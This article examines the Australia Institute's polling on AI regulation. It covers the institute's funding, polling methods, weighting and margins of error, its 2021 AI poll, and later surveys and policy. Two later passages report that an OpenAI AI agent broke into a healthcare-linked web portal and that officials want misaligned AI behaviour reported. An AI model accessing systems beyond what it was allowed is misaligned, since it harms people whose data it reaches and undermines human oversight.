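# The Australia Institute's polling on artificial intelligence

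## The Australia Institute and how its polls are made

The Australia Institute is a public policy think tank in Canberra. It opened in 1994, is a registered charity, and publishes research on tax, climate, inequality, foreign policy and the workings of government, usually to support a proposal of its own. Its chair, John McKinnon, prefers to call it "progressive". The institute describes its work as designed "to influence and persuade policymakers, politicians and to shift the public debate", and opinion polls are one of its tools. In August 2026, it asked 2,367 people whether they agreed that coal and gas companies should be free to buy unlimited carbon offsets for their projects and so "pollute as much as they want". *Polling* (2026) reports that 55% disagreed. Artificial intelligence is the subject of a small part of the institute's polling, and the main example came from its Centre for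 Responsible Technology, which has since closed.

Donations made up A$10.06 million, or 92%, of the Australia Institute's A$10.88 million revenue in the year to June 2025, according to the audited accounts in its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). Research commissioned by outside clients brought in $76,051. The Institute spent $148,783 on polling, up from $104,684 the year before. That was a little over 1% of its spending and roughly a ninth of what it spent on advertising and marketing.

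The Institute's donors include philanthropic trusts, individuals, businesses and unions. It refuses money from political parties. It does not name its largest backers, and a spokesperson said in The Guardian's *Some of Australia’s most influential thinktanks refuse to reveal their biggest donors* (2025) that this was because powerful voices had "targeted, rather than praised" other charities for funding work on inequality and emissions. The Grattan Institute, another think tank, lists every donation above $1,000. The Australia Institute's accounts show that $1.96 million, about a fifth of its donations, came from entities where one of its board members was also a director, but they do not name the entities. Readers of an Institute poll can usually find out which company ran it and that the Institute commissioned it, but not whose donation paid for it.

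### The Centre for Responsible Technology

The Australia Institute's *The People vs Tech* records that the Institute launched the Centre at a public event on 20 November 2019. At the launch, the Institute gave the Centre four subjects: raising "healthy digital kids", how organisations handle data, the effect of AI on Australian jobs, and rebuilding the "public square", meaning the places where people debate in public. AI was one of several subjects the Centre worked on, along with social media and data collection.

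The Centre's founders already favoured regulation. Peter Lewis, its first director, spoke of a crisis in the "unconstrained and unregulated march of digital disruption", and Ben Oquist, who then ran the Institute, wanted "guard rails and red lines". When the Australian Human Rights Commission published a discussion paper on technology, the Centre made specific demands on AI in the Australia Institute's *Stronger Controls Around Artificial Intelligence Needed*. It called for a process to stop AI from discriminating by gender, race or class, for impact statements before the launch of new AI, and for a named human to authorise every automated decision. It also backed a moratorium on facial recognition. The Centre's AI poll later asked the public about three of these issues: discrimination, human oversight of automated government decisions, and facial recognition.

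The Australia Institute's Centre for Responsible Technology is no longer active. Its page on the Institute's website, *Centre for Responsible Technology*, is now labelled "Defunct", and the newest item there is a submission to the federal government's consultation on safe and responsible AI. The exact end date is less clear. The last event listed in the Centre's *Past events* took place on 21 April 2023, and SXSW Sydney's *Peter Lewis*, a speaker biography for that October, still gave Lewis's title as executive director of the Centre. The contents list of the 2024–25 annual report includes the Institute's other programs but not the Centre. Lewis is now a fellow at the Centre of the Public Square, a similar venture in a different think tank, according to Per Capita's *Peter Lewis*.

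Lewis kept his existing job when he took the directorship in 2019. At the launch, the Institute introduced him as a director of Essential Media, a communications agency that runs campaigns for unions, charities and other progressive clients. The Centre bought its AI poll from the agency's polling arm, Essential Research. The ACT Legislative Assembly's *Lobbyist Details*, an official register of lobbyists in Canberra, lists him as one of two directors of Essential Media Communications Pty Ltd, which trades as Essential. A later biography, IIC's *Peter Lewis*, also describes him as its owner.

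The Australia Institute's *Peter Lewis* describes him as overseeing the fortnightly Essential Report, the firm's regular public poll. Davis and Perry (2022) thanked him as one of "the Essential Research team" in the acknowledgements of a University of Technology Sydney report. When the AI poll appeared, he both directed the client and was a director of the group whose research arm did the polling. His titles do not show what part he took in that survey, and whether the link should lower trust in the results is a separate question.

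### From question to published figure

The client who commissions a poll drafts the questions or approves the polling company's draft, and the results depend a lot on what is asked. In June 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 2,230 people, on the Institute's behalf, whether they would support a total ban on gambling advertisements, and 79% said yes. The same people then read a description of the federal government's partial restrictions. Of these people, 47% thought the restrictions were about right, and only 34% thought they did not go far enough. YouGov's tables for the Institute include both results, so a campaigner for a total ban and a minister defending the partial restrictions could each quote the survey accurately.

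Next the company finds respondents. Essential Research did this for the AI poll and for a poll by the Centre on personal data, which the Australia Institute's *New Research Shows Public Concern Over Data Harvesting* reports. YouGov and RedBridge Group, an Australian firm, conducted the Institute's recent polls. Both use online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Online polls are attractive partly because they can cost as little as a third of the price of telephone polls, the usual method in Australia until 2016, according to the political scientist Murray Goot in *The polls*, a chapter on the 2025 federal election.

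The company sets quotas, which are targets for how many people of each kind to include. Once it has enough women over 65, for example, it stops admitting them. For a poll YouGov ran for the Institute from 24 to 29 April 2025, the quotas covered age, gender, education, electoral region, household income, and past votes at the federal election and in the 2023 Voice referendum on an Indigenous advisory body.

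Quotas rarely fill perfectly, so the company then weights the answers, counting some respondents more than others. If 75 women and 25 men reply, but the population is half women and half men, each woman counts as two-thirds of a person and each man as two. When there are many traits to match, companies use rim weighting. They adjust the weights until the sample fits the population on age, then do the same for gender, which slightly upsets the fit on age, and repeat the cycle until the sample fits on every trait.

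Weighting corrects a lopsided sample, but at a cost in precision, because the result now leans heavily on a few people. The effective sample size measures that cost. It is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise, as the Australian Polling Council's *FAQ for journalists* explains. The usual formula, where w is each respondent's weight, is

n(effective) = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the example above, the weights add up to 100 and their squares to about 133, so the 100 respondents have an effective sample size of about 75. The proportion can be lower in real polls. YouGov's 1,500 respondents in April 2025 had an effective sample size of 893, about 60% of the actual number. RedBridge's 2,010 respondents in February 2026 had an effective sample size of 1,497, or about 74%.

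Finally, the client decides what to publish and when. Publication can follow quickly after the interviews. RedBridge finished interviewing for one survey on 12 February 2026 and dated its methodology statement the next day. The RedBridge Group's *Methodology Disclosure Statement* (2026) shows that this survey covered voting intention, the One Nation party, abortion, gas exports, political advertising and free speech. The client can release the results for each topic on a different day and never publish the questions it prefers to keep private.

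### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range around a result that allows for chance in who happened to be in the sample. At the usual 95% confidence level it is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the share of people giving an answer, as a decimal, and n is the effective sample size. The square root is the standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. About 95% of random samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure.

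In the April 2025 poll, the margin of error is widest for a result of 50%, where p(1−p) is 0.25. Dividing that by 893 and taking the square root gives 0.0167. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.033, or about 3.3 percentage points, which agrees with the ±3.27 that YouGov reported. Using 1,500 instead of 893 would ignore the weighting and understate the margin at 2.5 points. For a result of 80%, the margin falls to 2.6 points.

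The margin of error is larger for subgroups. YouGov's June 2026 gambling survey included only 111 people aged 18 to 24. The margin for that group is about 9 points even before accounting for weighting, so a gap of a few points between them and everyone else is weak evidence of a real difference.

All of this assumes random sampling, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. An online panel is not a random sample, because its members chose to join, and people who never go online or would never sign up for surveys have no chance of being in it. The Polling Council tells journalists that true random samples are "never the case in reality". Goot says that panel companies select by quota from a pool that is already unrepresentative, and that sampling error is the only kind of error they are happy to advertise.

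The 2025 election gives some idea of how large the other kinds of error can be. Labor won 55.2% of the two-party-preferred vote, the count after second preferences flow to one of the two main sides. All ten final national polls underestimated that share, by 2.9 points on average. RedBridge, polling with a partner firm, was 2.2 points too low, YouGov 3.0 and Essential 3.1. Chance alone would have put some of the ten too high. Goot considers several explanations, including the handling of undecided voters and herding, where pollsters drift towards one another's numbers, so the panels may not be the only cause. Interviewing more people does not reduce an error that every company shares. Polls on AI law can't be checked against a result in this way, because nobody ever counts the whole public's views.

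### What the companies must disclose

The Australian Polling Council is the polling industry's own body, and its disclosure rules bind only its members. Membership is voluntary, and Goot notes that most of the companies polling in the 2025 campaign had not joined. YouGov's *Australia’s leading pollsters come together* names YouGov and Essential's research group among the founders. The rules cover much more than voting intention. Under the council's *Code of Conduct*, members must comply whenever they or their clients deliberately publish a poll on public policy, which would include a survey about regulating AI.

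Members have to produce two statements. The short one, meant to appear with the results, gives the company, the client, the dates, the method, the target population and the sample size. The long one adds:

- the effective sample size or the weighting efficiency, and the margin of error that goes with it
- the traits used for weighting, the source of the population figures and the weighting method
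- the full wording of every published question, with any preamble and the answer options
- any earlier questions that may have materially influenced the answers
- how the company found its online respondents

If the client does not publish the long statement, the company must publish it on its own website within two business days of learning that the poll is public.

These rules are useful but have gaps. The duty to show wording covers published questions, so a client can ask ten questions, release three and leave most of the others undisclosed. An earlier question must be disclosed only if the company judges that it may have influenced a published one. RedBridge's February 2026 statement, for example, lists three questions on gas in a row: how much of Australia's gas respondents think is exported, whether the country exports too much, and whether exporters should pay a flat 25% tax. If respondents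 were asked them in that order, they had been thinking about the scale of exports before they were asked about the tax.

A company that posts a long statement on its own site has to keep it there for only two years, and the AI poll is older than that. The poll accompanied the Human Rights Commission's final report on technology in May 2021, the report that prompted Biometric Update's *Australian HRC calls for partial facial recognition moratorium, new AI oversight*. The Australian Polling Council's *Code of Conduct* (2021) is dated 1 June 2021, so these duties may not have applied to Essential when the Centre released the poll's results.

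## The case that the polls show public demand for AI rules

The Centre's AI poll accompanied *Human Rights and Technology*, the Australian Human Rights Commission's report of May 2021. The Commission is the federal body that handles discrimination complaints and advises the government on human rights. Essential Research had questioned 1,100 Australians, and The Australia Institute's *Majority of Australians Support Limits on Artificial Intelligence and Facial Recognition Technology* presented their answers as strong public endorsement of the report's key measures. That media release contains three results:

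| Measure | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Pause facial recognition in Australia until safeguards are in place | 55% | 15% |
| Require human oversight and accountability for all automated government decisions | 62% | 12% |
| Require all AI to comply with Australia's anti-discrimination laws | 60% | 13% |

The release has no breakdown by age, sex or party. It also summarises the questions instead of quoting them, so a gap of a few points between two measures could come from the wording. But all three results point the same way. Supporters outnumbered opponents by almost four to one on the pause and by about five to one on human oversight.

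Sampling error is unlikely to explain these majorities. If the effective sample size were only 660, about the same share of respondents as in YouGov's April 2025 poll, the margin of error on the smallest majority, the 55% who supported a pause, would be 3.8 points. Even at the low end, support would be just above 51%.

### What the three measures would do

Facial recognition software identifies people by comparing an image of a face with stored images. The poll's proposed pause on the software would end once safeguards existed, so people could support it without wanting a permanent ban. The pause was also broader than the Commission's proposal, since the release mentions no exceptions and Biometric Update described the Commission's version as a partial moratorium. If respondents understood that the pause had no exceptions, most of them backed a tighter restriction than the Commission had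 proposed.

The measure on government decisions combines oversight and accountability. Oversight means that a person can check and correct what the software decides, such as who qualifies for a payment. Accountability means that a person has to answer for the decision. An agency could have one without the other. For example, an official who signs off hundreds of automated decisions a day may take the blame for mistakes without having had time to catch them. The 62% supported both together. The Centre's earlier demand for a named human behind every decision went further.

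The third measure applies to private companies as well as the government. If a company's recruitment software rejected women more often than equally qualified men, the company would have to fix it or face a complaint. Australian law already prohibits sex and race discrimination in hiring, so in cases like this the measure means enforcing existing law when companies use AI. This falls short of a dedicated AI law, but it is still a binding rule, and only 13% opposed it.

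The Institute can reasonably argue from these results that most Australians wanted legal limits on both government and business use of AI, and that few objected. That support predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so it was not a reaction to chatbots.

### Lewis's argument for safeguards

Lewis said in the release that Australians were "ready to have the conversation" about how technology was developing. He also made a stronger claim, that they had seen two foreign models and wanted "something different". In China, he said, the state used video surveillance and a social credit system to control citizens, while in the United States the pursuit of profit turned people into "crash test dummies". None of the three published results concerns China or the United States, so this was his interpretation of why people answered as they did.

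Lewis's economic argument started from the pause on facial recognition, which would give Australia time to develop safeguards. Developers could then build privacy and non-discrimination into the technology, which Lewis thought would make Australian AI fairer and more effective. It could then become known for its design, as Swiss watches and Danish furniture are. He urged the government to adopt a long-term plan for the local industry.

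This is an answer to the common objection that regulation holds an industry back. If customers prefer AI with strong safeguards, companies that have to build them gain an advantage. But customers can't easily see whether, for example, a facial recognition system makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. Australian companies would need independent testing, or a long record of few failures, to earn a reputation for their safeguards. They would also have to compete with foreign companies that had carried on during the pause. The poll did not test any of this. It showed that the policy Lewis proposed was popular in Australia, which makes it easier for a government to adopt, but not that it would give Australian companies an advantage.

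### Later polls on related subjects

The 2021 poll appears to be the Institute's only published poll that names AI. The Institute seems to have published no polls on data centres, AI and jobs, deepfakes or a dedicated AI regulator. The lack of a question about a regulator matters most for the case, because the Commission's report had called for new oversight of AI as well as limits on its use.

The Institute has also kept working on AI without polling. In *Will the data centre “boom” make us better off?*, an Institute podcast episode, Blackman (2026) and the Institute's chief economist, Greg Jericho, discussed data centres, including an exemption that would let those in Queensland and the Northern Territory run on coal and gas. The Institute also runs a news site, The Point, where the Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young argued in November 2026 that voters were turning against data centres.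 The Point's *The US midterms should put Australian politicians on notice* (2026) relies on a Capital Brief Demos poll, not an Institute one, for evidence of Australian opinion.

The Australia Institute's polls most relevant to deepfakes are a long series on misleading political advertising. The series began in 2016, when 88% supported federal laws requiring truth in political ads. In a survey of 1,547 people on the night of the Voice referendum in October 2023, 87% wanted such laws in place before the next federal election and 4% disagreed. The same survey found that 72% were concerned about lies and misinformation on social media during the campaign. In another poll, of 1,089 people, 89% supported the laws, including 93% of Labor voters, 88% of Coalition voters and 92% of One Nation voters.

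A law against misleading political ads could cover fake videos of candidates, including those made with AI. So these polls show support for one kind of rule that would affect AI. They also show that demand for rules about false information crosses party lines, which the published results of the 2021 AI poll can't show. But the summaries of these polls don't mention AI, and respondents may have been thinking of ordinary attack ads.

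### The 2026 poll on online platforms

The Institute's strongest numbers come from a September 2026 YouGov poll of 1,042 voters about a digital duty of care, a legal duty on online platforms to take steps to keep their users safe. According to The Point, 93% wanted the law to compel platforms to provide a safe online environment and block harmful content. Most (83%) supported financial penalties for companies that facilitate the spread of illegal and dangerous content, and 50% supported jail for their executives. Almost three-quarters supported a right to seek compensation from big technology companies for harm, including majorities of every party's voters, and about one in eight opposed it.

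This poll adds to the case that Australians want binding rules because, unlike the 2021 poll, it covered punishment and compensation as well as duties. People often support a rule in principle but hesitate over the penalties. Support did fall as the penalties became harsher, but more than four in five still wanted fines. The result for jail is weaker because support was 50% and the margin of error was at least three points, so the true figure could be a small majority or a small minority.

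The results reported in The Point are about online platforms and don't mention AI. The public argument at the time was mostly about social media such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. But the communications minister, Anika Wells, said the government's proposed duty would also apply to chatbots, games and messaging services, so people who supported the duty were supporting a law that would cover some AI products, perhaps without knowing it. That isn't the same as supporting rules for AI in hiring, policing or government decisions, which were closer to the subject of the 2021 poll.

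### How campaigners used the results

The clearest documented use of the AI poll is in the Institute's own media release. The Institute published the release while the Commission's proposals were in the news, and used it to urge the government to act on them. There is no clear public record of a minister, a parliamentary committee or a newspaper relying on the poll's figures.

The government announced its duty of care on 8 September 2026, and the Department of Infrastructure's *Exposure Draft—Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) was open for comment until 22 September. The Point published the platform poll on 10 September, early in that period. Josh Bornstein, the Institute's director of corporate regulation, called the 93% result "astonishing" and said that politicians considering opposing stronger regulation would find the poll "very sobering". He used the compensation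 result to argue that the draft was too weak, because Australians wanted to be able to take civil action themselves.

The Institute then campaigned for a right to sue, with support from more than 80 civil society organisations and trade unions. In a deal with the Greens on 24 November, the government agreed to add that right. The next day, The Point's *Big Tech faces billion-dollar fines and lawsuits under sweeping safety reforms* (2026) again cited the 93% figure as proof of "overwhelming support" for stronger duties.

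Parliament passed the law on 25 November, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives. The maximum fine rose from A$109 million in the original proposal to 5% of a company's global revenue. *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026), a report by the American network ABC News, confirms that the law covers AI chatbots. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

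The final law was thus closer than the draft to what the poll's respondents had supported, but that does not show that the poll changed it. The poll can't have prompted the bill, which the government announced two days earlier. The official reason for the bill, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), was a statutory review that had found continuing harm online and "strong community expectations" of government action. Public opinion therefore played a part, but the government learned of it through the review.

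ABC News attributes the later changes to the Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, gives the same explanation. To illustrate the dispute over the bill's scope and effects, it links to two Institute articles criticising the bill. Neither account credits the Institute's poll with the changes. The poll may have helped the campaign, and the campaign may have strengthened the Greens' bargaining position, but nobody in the negotiations has said so publicly.

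### What the government did about AI

AI policy moved more slowly. After the Commission's report, the federal government consulted on automated decision-making, safe and responsible AI, and mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Committees of both houses of Parliament also held inquiries. The guardrails proposal most closely matched the 2021 poll, since it would have created legal duties for the riskiest uses.

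The government's National AI Plan, published in 2025, lists "Keep Australians safe" as one of its goals. *Government light touch regulation*, by the Institute's Centre for Future Work, criticises the plan and asks whether the government's approach will undermine Australians' trust in AI. It objects that the plan leaves workplace AI to other reviews and inquiries. Two of these, a review of recent workplace laws and an inquiry into minimum employment standards, have long terms of reference that do not mention AI. The paper's concern about trust, like Lewis's 2021 argument, assumes that people will accept AI more readily if they know that rules protect them.

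The government also set up an AI Safety Institute to respond to emerging risks and harms. Minderoo, a philanthropic foundation, welcomed the institute and the plan as "important steps in the right direction". Verian's *Understanding Australians reactions to artificial intelligence* describes a 2026 proposal for a national AI framework and an Office of AI as an attempt to balance the technology's benefits against its risks.

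Some government politicians have taken public distrust seriously. Andrew Charlton, a government MP, argued in 2026 that scepticism about AI was "the reasonable response" of people who suspected that they would carry the risks while others took the rewards. The government has promised mandatory national standards for data centres. Larger centres would have to cover their electricity and infrastructure costs and use as little water as possible. The Point's *'Imagine siding with the tech bros'* cites a warning by the Australian broadcaster ABC that the rules would not cover some of the biggest AI centres, because the government is not expected to apply them retrospectively.

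The push for a dedicated AI regulator gained strength after an AI agent from OpenAI broke into a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system in June 2026. The public did not learn of the breach until September. Parliament had already set up a committee on AI in August, and in October the committee sent early advice to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models before companies could train them in Australia. The committee cited the breach as evidence that Australian data needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory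 reporting of similar incidents.

In November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review of AI-related cyber risks. They included considering deadlines for companies to report misaligned AI behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers or users did not intend. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no new duty. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* links the government's proposed regulator directly to the breach. Ten days later, EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported that the plan was moving ahead and the review had also raised possible criminal-law changes for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct.

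The parliamentary committee published its final report on 24 November, with 46 recommendations. They included stronger copyright protection and legal rights for people over their own appearance, voice and likeness, which would bear on deepfakes. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* also lists a new safety regulator among the proposals. The Institute's AI poll was five years old by then, and these accounts trace the plans for a regulator to the breach and the official inquiries, not to any poll.

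## The case for reading the polls cautiously

Even if every figure in the Centre's 2021 AI poll is accurate, a sceptic could doubt that Australians want binding AI law. On each measure, over a quarter of respondents took no side, the Institute's summaries of the questions mention no costs, and the client already favoured the measures. People who agree that rules are needed may still disagree about who should enforce them. More recent surveys by other organisations make it possible to test these doubts.

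### People who took no side

Subtracting the supporters and opponents from 100% shows how many people were on neither side.

| Measure | Took no side | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|
| Pause facial recognition | 30% | 79% |
| Human oversight of automated government decisions | 26% | 84% |
| AI must comply with anti-discrimination laws | 27% | 82% |

The right-hand column, which a campaigner might prefer to quote, is fair only if the undecided people eventually split the same way as everyone else. Even if all the undecided people had become opponents, the pause would still have won by 55% to 45%, human oversight by 62% to 38% and the anti-discrimination rule by 60% to 40%.

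The 55% majority for the pause looks less secure once sampling error is considered. A margin of error of 3.8 points, an illustrative figure based on the weighting in YouGov's April 2025 poll, could mean that true support was as low as about 51%. If the poll also overstated support by a further three points, roughly the polls' error at the 2025 election, the figure would fall to about 48%. It is safer to say that supporters of the pause far outnumbered opponents than that most Australians wanted it.

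People who did take a side may not have held their views firmly. Minderoo Foundation's *AI* (2025) reports an online survey of 2,004 adults that the polling company Talbot Mills ran from 7 to 11 August 2025. When the company asked for the key issue facing Australia in one word, only one respondent mentioned AI. Asked directly, 69% called AI very or moderately important to them, but 39% did not know whether the government had made any laws to manage its risks. Uncertainty is also common on newer subjects such as data centres. Talbot Mills Research's *Consolidated findings* (2026) reports that in a May 2026 survey of 1,011 adults, 27% were unsure whether they viewed data centres favourably, and 35% did not know what they were.

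The evidence is mixed on whether people would want fewer rules if they knew more about AI. The Tech Policy Design Institute, a Canberra think tank, surveyed more than 2,300 people. Those who broadly understood AI were 39% more likely to support regulation than those who knew little or nothing about it, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide*. In the Minderoo survey, though, when people had to choose between strict and minimal rules, 53% of AI users chose strict ones, compared with 79% of non-users. Users are younger on average, so using AI may not explain the difference.

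### How wording changes the result

The Minderoo survey put several questions about regulation to the same people in the same week, and the answers varied enormously.

| Question | Support for regulation |
|---|---|
| Does Australia need clear laws on how AI is developed and used? | 86% agreed |
| Strict or minimal rules, after pressing those who first chose "balanced"? | 64% strict |
| Heavy regulation, or would government involvement stifle AI's benefits? | 59% heavy regulation |
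| Strict, balanced or minimal rules? | 28% strict |

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey presents, may explain part of the 86%. In the same survey, 45% agreed that it was better to allow innovation and deal with AI problems as they arose. Yet only 4% chose minimal rules, which the survey described as letting the market decide and regulating "if issues arise". The mention of the market may have put some people off, but it is unlikely to account for the whole gap. The three published results of the 2021 poll also come from questions about single proposals, so they probably resemble the 86% more than the 28%.

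Talbot Mills repeated the three-way question with 2,010 adults from 20 to 28 January 2026, and Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports the results. In the survey, 36% chose strict rules "that limit risk, even if it slows innovation", 53% chose a balanced approach and 5% chose minimal rules. The company then asked those who had chosen balance which way they leaned, "even if only slightly". Adding these leaners to the original groups produced 69% for strict rules and 22% for minimal rules. Almost half of the 69% had first chosen the balanced approach.

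The balanced option was easy to like because it offered both protection and innovation, with no indication of which would take priority if they conflicted. Most people in Minderoo's focus groups favoured it but had little idea what it would involve. But the option included "clear rules to protect people", so counting its supporters as opponents of regulation would be as misleading as counting them all as supporters of strict rules.

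A different question from August 2025 is better evidence than the Institute's own poll that Australians want binding law, because it offered voluntary guidelines as an alternative. 11% wanted guidelines alone, 27% wanted legally enforceable laws and 57% wanted both, so 84% wanted enforceable laws. However, the question didn't specify what the laws would require.

Earlier questions can shift answers too. In August, Talbot Mills asked the same respondents twice about strict, balanced and minimal rules. Support for strict rules was 28% the first time and 35% later in the survey, after people had heard more about AI. In January it was 36%, eight points above the first August figure. The Safe AI Campaign saw the January figure as a sign that patience "may be wearing thin". That may be right, but support had risen by seven points within the August survey alone.

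The effect of mentioning practical difficulties is clearest where the survey and the focus groups covered similar proposals. In the survey, 85% supported requiring employers to consult, retrain and move staff whose jobs AI threatened. A similar proposal was the least popular of four in the focus groups, where most people thought it put too much pressure on employers and might be unfair to small businesses. Requiring AI companies to have directors based in Australia had 83% support in the survey, but many focus group participants thought it would be too hard to manage. Six focus groups can't measure national opinion, but they suggest that some of the support in surveys would weaken once people began to argue about the details.

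Even the balance of hope and worry that polls find about AI depends on the answer options they offer. In January 2026, 46% of Talbot Mills' respondents said that the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, and 33% said the opposite. Six weeks later, the annual poll by the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, found 64% and 34%. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much so quickly.

Much of the difference comes from people who gave no view. Talbot Mills offered "unsure" as an answer and 21% chose it, while only about 2% of the Lowy respondents took neither side. If those people are excluded, the share who thought the risks were greater rises to 58% in the Talbot Mills survey and 65% in the Lowy poll, and the gap shrinks from 18 points to seven. The Lowy Institute's question, given in *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), was about "potential" risks and benefits "to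 society". Talbot Mills' wording was plainer, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

The samples differed as well. Talbot Mills used an online survey with quotas. The Lowy poll surveyed 2,013 people from a panel whose members the Social Research Centre had recruited at random by phone or address (Lyons-Jones, 2026, *Lowy Institute Poll 2026*). Random recruitment makes this the better sample in principle, but its cumulative response rate was 2.6%, so it still depended on the small minority who agreed to join the panel and then answered.

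Comparisons over time are safer when the pollster keeps the question the same. The Lowy figure was 52% in 2024, 64% in March 2026 and 65% in a later survey covered by Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026). The 12-point rise to March is well outside the margin of error, but the one-point rise since then is within it. Growing worry makes demand for rules more plausible, but the question was not about rules.

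### Polls with different clients

The Australia Institute commissioned its AI poll to support measures that the Centre already wanted, and the Centre's director was also a director of the pollster's parent company. These are reasons for caution even if the interviews were sound, because a client can influence the result by choosing what to ask. Minderoo's surveys have the same weakness. The report on its August 2025 research found "clear opportunities for Minderoo to articulate a role for the government" and identified children's safety as the most fruitful subject.

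A survey backed by a company that sells AI is more informative. *AI Adoption in Australia* (Herrington, Biddle and colleagues, 2026), an Australian National University study with Google as a partner, surveyed 3,577 adults in October 2025. About two-thirds agreed that the government was responsible for governing the use of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text and images). On election campaigns, only 11% thought no AI regulations were needed, while 61% wanted AI banned altogether and 78% wanted penalties for using deepfakes. These results are more direct evidence on deepfakes than the Institute's long series of polls on misleading political ads.

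In the ANU study, around six in ten people also agreed that organisations should be responsible for governing their own use of generative AI, and almost as many said the same of individual users. Respondents could agree with every option, so the two-thirds who wanted government involved did not necessarily reject self-regulation.

The Technology Council of Australia, an industry group, surveyed more than 2,500 employees. Only 51% trusted officials to understand AI well enough to regulate it, according to Dudley-Nicholson in *Aussie workers sceptical of AI coming for their jobs*. The Council's chief executive, Damian Kassabgi, argued for an "opportunity-first approach" to regulation. But people can want AI rules and still doubt that the government will write good ones, so the 51% figure is little evidence of whether they want regulation.

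The Tech Policy Design Institute found much broader support, with 85% in favour of government oversight. It also found that 70% would use AI more if strong rules were in place, which fits Lewis's argument that safeguards could help the industry. But people are not always good at predicting their own behaviour, and 58% of the adults in Talbot Mills' January survey were already using AI. The Tech Policy Design Institute is independent of the Australia Institute but has its own position on regulation. Its director, Johanna Weaver, presented the findings as proof that regulation "isn't red tape".

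Tech Mirror, the think tank's podcast, describes how its researchers divided the public into four groups. The largest, at 45%, was open to AI but waiting for clear safeguards. Another 28% were technology enthusiasts who saw regulation as good for the economy, and 15% were sceptics who wanted protection first. Only the remaining 12% preferred to handle AI on their own terms. If those descriptions are fair, support for rules extends well beyond people who dislike the technology.

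Other surveys have also found majority support for regulating AI. In Melbourne Business School's study of 47 countries, 77% of Australian respondents thought regulation was necessary, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Australia Lags in Trust of AI Despite Growing Use*. Government News' *Mandate for stronger AI regulation* dates the study to between November 2024 and January 2025. Essential also found a majority for more AI regulation in August 2025, when its client was a newspaper, according to The Guardian's *Guardian Essential poll* (2025). That makes it hard to attribute the 2021 majorities to the Australia Institute's role as client. All these surveys could still overstate support if their questions presented regulation as having no drawbacks.

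### Support for rules is not support for one regulator

The strongest result for a dedicated AI regulator is also one of the oldest. University of Queensland researchers surveyed 1,141 Australians in January and February 2024, and 86% wanted a new government body for AI. Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024), in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, compared this body to the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines. Two-thirds of respondents also supported a six-month pause in AI development so that regulators could catch up. The researchers themselves recommended a dedicated regulator, but their article does not mention its cost or how it would share work with existing agencies.

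Later results are less emphatic. In Minderoo's August 2025 survey, 79% supported an independent AI oversight body, but 13 of the other 14 measures were more popular. In the ANU study that October, 48% agreed that an independent authority should govern generative AI, the lowest figure for any of the six options. Only about 17% disagreed, while 35% neither agreed nor disagreed.

The fall from 86% to 48% does not mean support for a regulator collapsed. A government body like the medicines regulator may sound quite different from an "independent authority", and the ANU question asked who should be responsible, not whether to create a new body. People's answers about independence are also hard to interpret. In the Minderoo survey, 81% wanted the government to play a stronger role in overseeing AI, and 62% wanted AI governance to be independent of both government and big tech, so at least 43% agreed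 with both. They may have had in mind a public body that ministers can't direct, or may have just liked the sound of each statement.

*Australian's attitudes to AI, trust and regulation* reports that Charlton argued against a central AI regulator at the launch of the Tech Policy Design Institute's findings in 2026. He argued that AI was part of every industry, so a single authority would duplicate the work of existing regulators. The government wanted each regulator to treat AI as part of its core job, while the AI Safety Institute identified new risks, decided which agency should handle them and provided technical help.

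The think tank's survey came closer than most to testing this alternative. It found that 49% preferred rules for particular sectors, such as healthcare or policing, either alone or combined with a general AI Act. The figure does not separate people who want only sector rules, and who might agree with Charlton, from people who also want a new general law.

Talbot Mills asked people to choose a single answer for who should be most responsible for managing AI's risks. In January 2026, 38% chose the government, 27% technology companies, 12% the general public and 9% international bodies. The government's share had fallen four points since August, even though support for strict rules rose. The question did not specify which part of government should do the work.

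People also responded well to an approach with far fewer legal duties. Only 9% of the January respondents had heard of the AI Safety Institute or the National AI Plan. After reading short, favourable descriptions, 57% thought the institute would be effective and 54% thought the same of the plan. So a government could find majority support for either expert advice and coordination or a new regulator, depending on which it described.

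Respondents to these polls were not given a direct choice between a new AI regulator and stronger powers for existing regulators, with the cost of each stated. The polls also predate September 2026, when the public learned that an AI agent had got into the healthcare portal. According to iTnews, the government has since dropped Charlton's objection and proposed a safety regulator, so the polls can't measure what Australians think of that proposal.
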